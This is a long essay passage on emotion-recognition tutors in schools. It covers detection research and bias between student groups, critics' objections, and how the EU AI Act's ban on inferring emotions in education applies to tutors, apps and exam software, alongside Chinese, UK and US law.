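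Newer methods need much less data from each person. Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition*, adapt a model using only a short video of the person's neutral face. The model first learns from pairs of other people how to convert one person's features into another's style while keeping the expression the same. It does this by matching the average and spread of its internal measurements. For a new person, only a small part of the model adjusts to the neutral frames, and the part that chooses the label stays the same. The adjustment takes about a second for each batch of frames and doesn't require the original training data.

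The researchers tested the method on ten people from each of four collections. In one, people received painful stimuli in a laboratory and the model had to recognise pain. The method raised the average F1 score from 65 to 78 out of 100 and improved the score for all ten people. A model trained on labelled footage of the same people scored 90. In another collection, where the stress labels came from people's own reports, the method raised the score from 45 to 70, while a model trained on labelled footage scored 97.5.

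In the pain test, the person with the lowest score after adaptation was in an older age group, and the model missed many of that person's reactions because they were weaker and more varied. Sharafi and colleagues didn't test students or compare cultural groups, but students with restrained expressions could present the same difficulty. A neutral video shows only a student's face at rest, so it wouldn't reveal that Ayu smiles when she is confused.

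To learn that Ayu's smile can be a sign of confusion, a tutor would need repeated evidence that she was confused when she smiled. Her answers to the next few questions might provide it.

### Using what the student does

Students can hide confusion more easily in their facial expressions than in their answers to algebra problems. Tutoring programs already log wrong answers, pauses and requests for hints, and developers can use these logs with or without a camera. In Okur's labelling study, detectors that used logs scored higher than camera detectors in six of the eight comparisons.

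Even information as simple as a web address can help. In *Detecting Behavioral Engagement of Students in the Wild*, Okur, Aslan and colleagues (2017) recorded 28 ninth-grade students in two classes to detect whether they were on task. Their program labeled students off task if they had left the learning site, and otherwise classified them by face and posture. When they trained it on one class and tested it on the other, adding the web address raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.82. Most of the improvement was in detecting off-task students, for whom the score rose from 0.63 to 0.79. The researchers didn't test the web address without the camera, so it's unclear how much the video added.

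In *Context Matters*, Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of context. One model names the student's actions in successive parts of a two-minute video, and a language model then uses that sequence and information about the classroom to decide whether the student was engaged. Knowing what classmates are doing could make a detector less dependent on one country's idea of attention. Looking down means something different when the whole class is writing than when everyone else is watching a demonstration.

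But logs also record habits, and habits vary between places. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, built emotion detectors from the logs of urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on one group were less accurate on the others, though they transferred better between urban and suburban students than to rural ones. Training on all three groups helped but didn't remove the problem. This suggests that replacing the camera with logs won't by itself make a detector work equally well everywhere.

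A much larger study was more encouraging. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019), in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, used a school year of logs from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. They grouped students by how they used the platform and by demographic features. Models trained on one group worked nearly as well on another group as that group's own model did. Results became unstable when models were trained on fewer than 1,500 students, so some apparent gaps between groups in smaller studies may come from sample size. However, students who use the same platform may have more in common than students in different countries.

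The latest study to compare groups of students again found possible gaps in detector performance. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) studied pupils at an American middle school who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor. They asked the pupils to answer "Who am I?" twenty times and grouped them by their answers. The confusion detector's area under the curve was 0.55, barely better than guessing, for pupils who named a particular West African nationality, and 0.66 for pupils who named other races or nationalities. The boredom detector's was 0.56 for pupils who described themselves as good students and 0.72 for those who said nothing about themselves as learners.

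Gaps between kinds of learner were more common than gaps by race or gender, so a company that checked only the official categories could miss some of them. But only 95 pupils had the data needed for the analysis, and some groups had about ten members. With 112 comparisons, chance alone would probably produce some differences large enough to flag. Nasiar and colleagues sensibly treat the results as a list of groups to check in larger samples. The classroom observers who supplied the labels could also have misread the West African pupils.

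### Asking the student

The simplest repair is to ask students how they feel. EmoSense does this while also analysing their faces. Students watch a short video or read material on their own devices, then report whether they are, for example, curious, confused or interested. Teachers see how many students in the class feel each emotion, and each student gets a personal report. By June 2026, more than 50 students aged 10 to 15 had tried it outside school, and NTU Singapore had scheduled a pilot in a secondary-school science laboratory for July.

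Combining the two sources helps only if the system handles disagreements between them sensibly. *Says Who?* (Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, 2024), a study of 124 American middle-school pupils playing a science game, shows how common these disagreements may be. A character in the game periodically texted the pupils to ask how they felt, and trained observers in the room recorded how they seemed. The table gives each emotional state's share of the answers.

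| State | Pupils' own reports | Observers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Bored | 31.7% | 4.7% |
| Focused | 28.9% | 82.2% |
| Happy | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Confused | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Frustrated | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The game's question mostly appeared when pupils reached certain milestones, so the two methods didn't sample the same moments. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not why pupils reported boredom nearly seven times as often as observers saw it. Observers may have missed boredom because a bored pupil who keeps working looks focused.

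The researchers then trained detectors on each set of answers, using only the game's logs, and applied them to the same 15,964 twenty-second stretches of play. The two boredom detectors correlated at 0.09 and the two confusion detectors at 0.01. A confusion detector's results would therefore depend heavily on whose answers the developer used to train it.

Neither set of labels was clearly better. The boredom detector based on pupils' reports was linked to low confidence and low interest in the subject. The one based on observers' labels had a stronger link to poorer learning, with a correlation of −0.39 among only 46 pupils. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different parts of a pupil's experience and that researchers gain from using both.

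Self-reports also have cultural biases. Some pupils give the answer that makes them look good, which depends partly on what their culture considers shameful. Pupils may use different words for the same experience, and the translation of a word such as "confused" may not cover the same feelings. Ayu's typed "ok" was an example of an unreliable self-report.

Ayu might admit confusion to a program if she were sure that nobody else would see her answer. EmoSense gives teachers class totals, but NTU Singapore also suggests that teachers could identify pupils who repeatedly report anxiety or frustration. That might get some pupils help, but it also gives pupils who fear the teacher's opinion a reason to answer carefully.

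### What a test by group should report

If misreading is a measurable fault, supporters of repair should expect developers to measure it before schools use a tutor. An average accuracy score isn't enough, because a tutor can score well on average and still do more harm than good for one group of students.

A useful report would describe the students' ages, schools and backgrounds, the size of each group, and how the developers assigned students to groups. Asking students about their background, as Nasiar's team did, is better than judging it from their faces. The developers should record every group with the same equipment in the same lessons, and test the detector on students who weren't in the training data.

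The sample has to be large enough to reveal a gap between groups. If a detector finds 70% of confused moments, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1², or about 81 confused moments from each group, if the moments were independent. But one student's moments tend to resemble each other. If each student supplies 20 moments and those moments correlate at 0.2, the number needed per group is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, which makes it about 390 moments from twenty students. With only five moments per student, about 150 moments from thirty students would be enough. Even then, the estimated difference between two groups could be off by about 14 points, so detecting small gaps would take much larger samples.

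The report should also state who labelled the students, where those annotators grew up, what training they had and how often they agreed, both within and between groups. The observation method that Zambrano's team used is a good model. To adapt it to another country, one of its developers works with two observers to write a coding scheme that suits the local culture. The observers then have to agree with each other, not with someone certified in the United States.

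For each group, developers should publish the share of confused moments the tutor missed, the share of other moments that set off a false alarm, and the share of alarms that were right. Developers who repair a detector should give these figures for before and after the repair. Such a comparison would have shown whether Singh's adjustment narrowed the gap. They should also give the figures for the same tutor with its camera off, because even a repaired detector may add little to the information in the tutor's logs.

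Finally, the developers should compare the tutor's estimates with private reports from the students, again separately for each group. Where the two disagree, the students' next answers can help show which was right. If students in one group often smile, report that they understand and then get the next question wrong, the tutor shouldn't treat their smiles as a reason to make the work harder.

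## The case for keeping emotion recognition away from students

Even if a developer ran that whole test, published every figure and found only small gaps between groups, the tutor would still use a camera to monitor students and infer feelings they may prefer to keep to themselves. Some critics object to this, so they want schools to drop emotion recognition rather than improve it.

The most detailed statement of this view is *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. The report examines emotion recognition in Chinese policing, driving and education, and calls for a ban on designing, selling or using it. The same year in *Nature*, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, compared the technology to the lie detector and asked for laws to protect people from unproven uses of it. Her proposal could still allow uses proven to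 work, but ARTICLE 19's ban would not. Luke Stark, who commented on drafts for ARTICLE 19, has argued with Jevan Hutson that software of this kind revives physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from appearance.

### Objections that accuracy would not meet

ARTICLE 19 argues that the emotion recognition market depends on three false assumptions: that expressions are universal, that they reveal feelings, and that software can read them reliably enough to justify decisions. It says scientists have been discrediting all three for decades. That goes too far on the first, since people in six countries agreed on much of what faces mean. The criticism of the other two is stronger, at least when a tutor reads a single student, because Cowen's models predicted feelings only weakly from one person's recording.

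Marda and Jakubowska, of ARTICLE 19 and the digital rights network EDRi, reject the idea of training the software until it becomes accurate, because they think these systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do". They cite Barrett's review as finding no reliable link between faces and feelings. But that doesn't mean software can never do better than chance, especially if it also uses the pupil's answers. EPIC, an American privacy group, gives a more specific reason for doubt. It points out that people often look calm or amused when they are angry or under stress, to smooth over a social situation, and Ayu's smile is an example.

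Marda and Jakubowska also object that people cannot disprove the system's conclusions about them. A pupil who gets the wrong mark for an algebra problem can show the teacher her working. If the software records that she was bored on Tuesday, she can only say that she wasn't, and the school decides whether to believe her. Private self-reports would give developers some evidence about average errors but wouldn't settle a dispute about one pupil on one day.

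The next objection is that students can't freely refuse. A technician at Hanwang Education, whose classroom cameras photograph whole classes once a second, told a reporter that the company suggests schools ask for students' consent, but that if a school doesn't, "there's nothing we can do". Hu Ling, a law professor in Shanghai, points out that schools can evaluate, punish and expel students, so parents won't risk their children's futures by opposing the school. ARTICLE 19 found that none of the few students reporters had interviewed supported their school's system. Students with a complaint may have been more likely to speak to reporters, so this can't show how common opposition is. At one school in Inner Mongolia, students unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

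Critics also expect students to perform for the camera. Chinese academics worry that pupils will develop "performative personalities" and fake interest, and some pupils had already found that the software rated them as focused if they stared straight ahead. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, thinks schools could reduce this effect by never tying the results to rewards or punishments. Xiong Bingqi of Shanghai Jiaotong University would remove the cameras. He Shanyun's remedy could work for a tutor that uses its estimates only to choose the next hint, as long as students believe that nobody else sees the estimates. A pupil in Beijing feared that universities might learn about his inattentive moments, and a promise of privacy from his school might not reassure him.

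ARTICLE 19 warns that people who know software is judging them will conform to "good" forms of self-expression. If the software was trained to recognize attention using one group of students, pupils from other groups have to imitate that group's expressions to get a good score, much as MetaPal taught a language student that expressing gratitude requires a smile. Some Chinese companies claim that everyone shows emotion alike, while others want models trained on "Chinese faces". ARTICLE 19 worries about how the first approach would affect ethnic minorities, and the second would not obviously help them either unless the training data included their faces.

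ARTICLE 19's last concern is that schools find new uses for a system once they have it. The secondary school in Hangzhou that scanned pupils' expressions had installed face recognition in 2017 so that pupils could pay for lunch. Soon it also used face recognition to monitor library loans and to compile a yearly report, shared with parents, on what each child ate. The vice principal acknowledged that the classroom cameras might mark sick pupils as inattentive for resting their heads on their desks, and suggested that the school nurse could keep a list of pupils who were ill. The school could have corrected the error this way, but only by adding health information to the system. It announced in 2019 that it had stopped assessing facial expressions, though the cameras still detected heads on desks.

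The danger that records will be put to new uses is greatest when a school holds them, and much smaller if a program processes the video on the student's own device and deletes it. But the argument from consent applies to any system that a school requires, however accurate it is and however little it stores.

### The European Union's ban

European law reflects much of this reasoning. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban, which covers only these settings, has applied since 2 February 2025.

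The article doesn't mention faces, cameras or biometric data, which is data that software derives from a person's body or behaviour. The limit to biometric data comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect. The Commission reasons that the ban should match the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers only inferences from biometric data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

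The European Commission's *Recital 44* page reproduces the part of the Act's introduction that gives the lawmakers' reasons. The recital expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, particularly because people express emotions very differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. It lists the systems' shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and results that generalise poorly. It also cites the imbalance of power between an institution and the people it teaches or employs.

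Some commentators fear that the EU ban depends too much on the weak science and would lose its basis if the software improved. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, replies that the ban rests mainly on the imbalance of power, so even the most accurate system would stay illegal. He is right that such a system would be illegal under the current law, because the article sets no accuracy threshold. But the recital gives both reasons, and the EU has to keep its list of banned practices under review. A company with good evidence could therefore ask lawmakers to change the rule, though it couldn't claim an exemption in the meantime.

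The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act, adding bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged. National authorities can fine those who break the emotion ban up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

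### Tutors, apps and exam software under the ban

A school that gives pupils a tutor like MathBuddy, with the webcam on, would almost certainly break the rule. The Commission says that education institutions may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. The Act doesn't list confusion among its examples of emotions, but the Commission wants the term "emotion" read broadly, and its own examples of banned uses include measuring boredom, motivation and satisfaction with learning. It also says companies can't escape the ban by referring to emotions as attitudes.

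Detecting a smile is legal because the guidelines don't count it as emotion recognition, but they do count concluding that the person is happy. In the tutor that Feng and colleagues built, the software that measures the smile is legal, since it passes to a language model only that the student "strongly smiles". The language model then adapts its reply to how the student seems to feel, so the system as a whole probably falls under the ban. In Europe, the legality of Nanjing University's count of raised heads would similarly depend on whether the university treated the count as a measure of attention.

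A different rule applies when a student chooses to use a tutor at home. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning app with emotion recognition, which is legal outside an education institution but illegal if an institution requires students to use it. The guidelines give no example of a teacher who only recommends an app. By the logic of the ban, the legality of a recommendation should depend on whether a student can ignore it without falling behind.

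The same software can thus be legal when Ayu uses it on her own on Saturday and illegal when her school assigns it as homework on Monday, although it misreads her equally often on both days. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that lawmakers doubted the science but still banned the technology only in a few settings. This narrow ban makes more sense if its purpose is to limit the power of schools, because Ayu can delete an app she chose herself. But if her parents chose it and read its reports, she may be no freer than she is in class.

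Emotion recognition is still legal outside schools and workplaces, but the Act classes it as high-risk there, so its makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Their training data must also take account of the places and people the system is for, so part of the proposed repair will be a legal duty. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

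It may be illegal, even at home, to repair a tutor by having it guess a student's ethnic group from her face, as Singh's program did, and choose its settings accordingly. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, with a narrow exception for features that are a technically necessary part of another service. Researchers may still label lawfully collected pictures by group. The 2026 amendment also extends an earlier permission for companies to process data on ethnicity to find and correct bias. They must show that no other data would do, and delete the data afterwards.

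The ban does not cover emotion inferred from typed text, because the words are not biometric data. A school could therefore run MathBuddy's text detector on Ayu's "ok" with the webcam off, but it could not analyse how she typed the word, since the Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric. It is less clear whether the ban covers tutoring logs. Wrong answers and requests for hints seem to fall outside it, but pauses before answers might not, because the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics and the guidelines don't mention pauses. The boundary depends on how intrusive a method is and has little to do with accuracy, since text detectors make mistakes too.

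Exam software can also fall on either side of the ban. A university may track a student's eye movements during an online exam to detect forbidden notes, because that doesn't infer an emotion. If the software also estimates anxiety, the ban applies. Kupiec is concerned about a case in between, where the software concludes that a student *intends* to cheat. He writes that Article 5(1)(f) explicitly covers intentions. The article mentions only emotions, but the Commission interprets it to include intentions, so he is right that they are covered. Software that reports only "looked away for nine seconds" would be legal, and a teacher could then infer cheating herself. She could often be wrong, since students look away to think.

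| System | School uses or requires it | Student chooses it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or voice software that infers interest, boredom or frustration | Banned | Legal, high-risk |
| Software that infers emotion from typing rhythm | Banned | Legal, high-risk |
| Software that infers emotion from typed words | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Exam software that only tracks where the eyes move | Outside the ban | – |
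| Exam software that also infers anxiety | Banned | – |

The exceptions are narrow. A school may use emotion recognition to assist a student with autism or to make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students, but not to look for signs of depression or burnout or to monitor students' general wellbeing. A safety reason has to concern life or health, so preventing theft doesn't count.

The Commission also allows emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results can't affect a student's evaluation. Kupiec suggests more broadly that the ban applies only where the output can affect the learner's legal or factual situation. On that reading, a school might defend a tutor that shows its estimates only to the student. This would be risky, because the Commission limits its exception to role-play, and its ban on inferring interest and attention doesn't depend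 on whether the results can affect the student.

### China, the United Kingdom and the United States

Other large jurisdictions rely mainly on data protection and consent, which critics consider the weakest safeguard in schools. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric data, and all data about children under 14, as sensitive. Organisations can use such data only if they have a specific purpose and a real need for it, and for children under 14 they also need a parent's consent. Local authorities can be stricter. ARTICLE 19 reports that Shenzhen's education bureau decided against online video surveillance of kindergarten classrooms because it wanted to protect pupils' privacy.

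The United Kingdom left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent ban. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the country's data protection law, has warned organisations against using emotion analysis. Marda and Jakubowska report that the Commissioner said the technology may never work. A British school that ignored the warning would have to show under data protection law that its processing was fair and necessary, but it wouldn't be breaking a specific rule against emotion recognition.

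The United States has no comparable federal ban either. A federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect video of a child under 13. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect measurements of a person's face, but exempts public bodies. New York State banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, but the ban is about identifying people, so it might not apply to a camera that estimated confusion without recognising anyone. At fifteen, Ayu would be too old for the special protection that China and the United States give young children, though pupils her age may care a great deal about who sees them struggle.

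### Replies to the ban

Opponents of the ban say it gives up real benefits. The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023) calls most criticism of the technology misguided and says it fails to consider what the technology could do for people. In education, the most persuasive example is a pupil who sits through a whole term without asking for help. A tutor that detected her confusion might help her before she failed.

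The ban still allows some research on such tutors. The Act exempts systems that researchers build and use solely for science, so a university can pay volunteers to test one in a laboratory. Trials of a commercial product in ordinary classrooms are much harder to fit into the exemption, and companies have less reason to fund work on something they can't sell to schools. This is a drawback of the ban, since laboratory tests can't show how a tutor would affect pupils over a school year.

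It is unclear how much pupils lose without emotion recognition, because no trial has shown that reading faces, rather than giving timely help, improves learning. Schools may still use answers, requests for hints, typed messages and pupils' own reports. The evidence of harm is also thin. ARTICLE 19's account of Chinese schools relies largely on press interviews, and nobody has measured how much pupils in monitored classes learn. Lawmakers therefore acted without good evidence on either side. Caution is easier to defend for children who can't refuse than for adults who choose an app, and the EU's rules roughly follow that distinction.

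Another reply is that teachers read faces all day, make biased mistakes and face no comparable rule. This weakens the critics' argument that a pupil can't disprove a computer's judgment that she was bored, because she can't disprove a teacher's either. It does less to weaken their other arguments. A teacher's impression usually fades, while software can store an estimate for every minute of a school year and send it to parents. A teacher also can't watch thirty faces at once, so pupils have moments when nobody is judging them. A school that wrote down teachers' guesses about every pupil's mood would deserve much of the same criticism, though Article 5(1)(f) wouldn't apply to it.

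General-purpose assistants are the hardest problem for enforcement. Companies now sell models that process video and audio of their users, and some can identify confusion in short video clips without special training. A pupil who turns on the camera to show her geometry homework also shows her face. If the assistant replies more gently because she looks upset, it has used her expression, even though it wasn't sold as an emotion detector and its records contain no emotion labels.

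The guidelines don't make clear which systems the phrase "to infer emotions" covers. A footnote includes technology that is capable of inferring emotions when a company puts it on the market. Read literally, that could cover almost any model that accepts video, which would make it difficult to offer one to schools. A narrower reading, which considers only what the company says its product is for, would let a tutor read faces as long as the advertising didn't mention it. Kupiec's approach is more workable. He argues that a system should be judged by how an institution relies on it in practice, including misuse that the institution could reasonably foresee.

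Regulators could test for this by putting the same question to an assistant many times, with a puzzled face on camera in half the trials and a relaxed one in the rest, and comparing the replies. If the assistant consistently simplified its explanations for the puzzled face, it would be responding to the student's apparent state, whatever its maker called the feature. They would need to repeat the test with people from several cultural groups, because an assistant might respond to confusion in one group's faces but not in another's. To avoid the problem, a school could keep the camera off except when a pupil is showing her work, and then point it at the paper.
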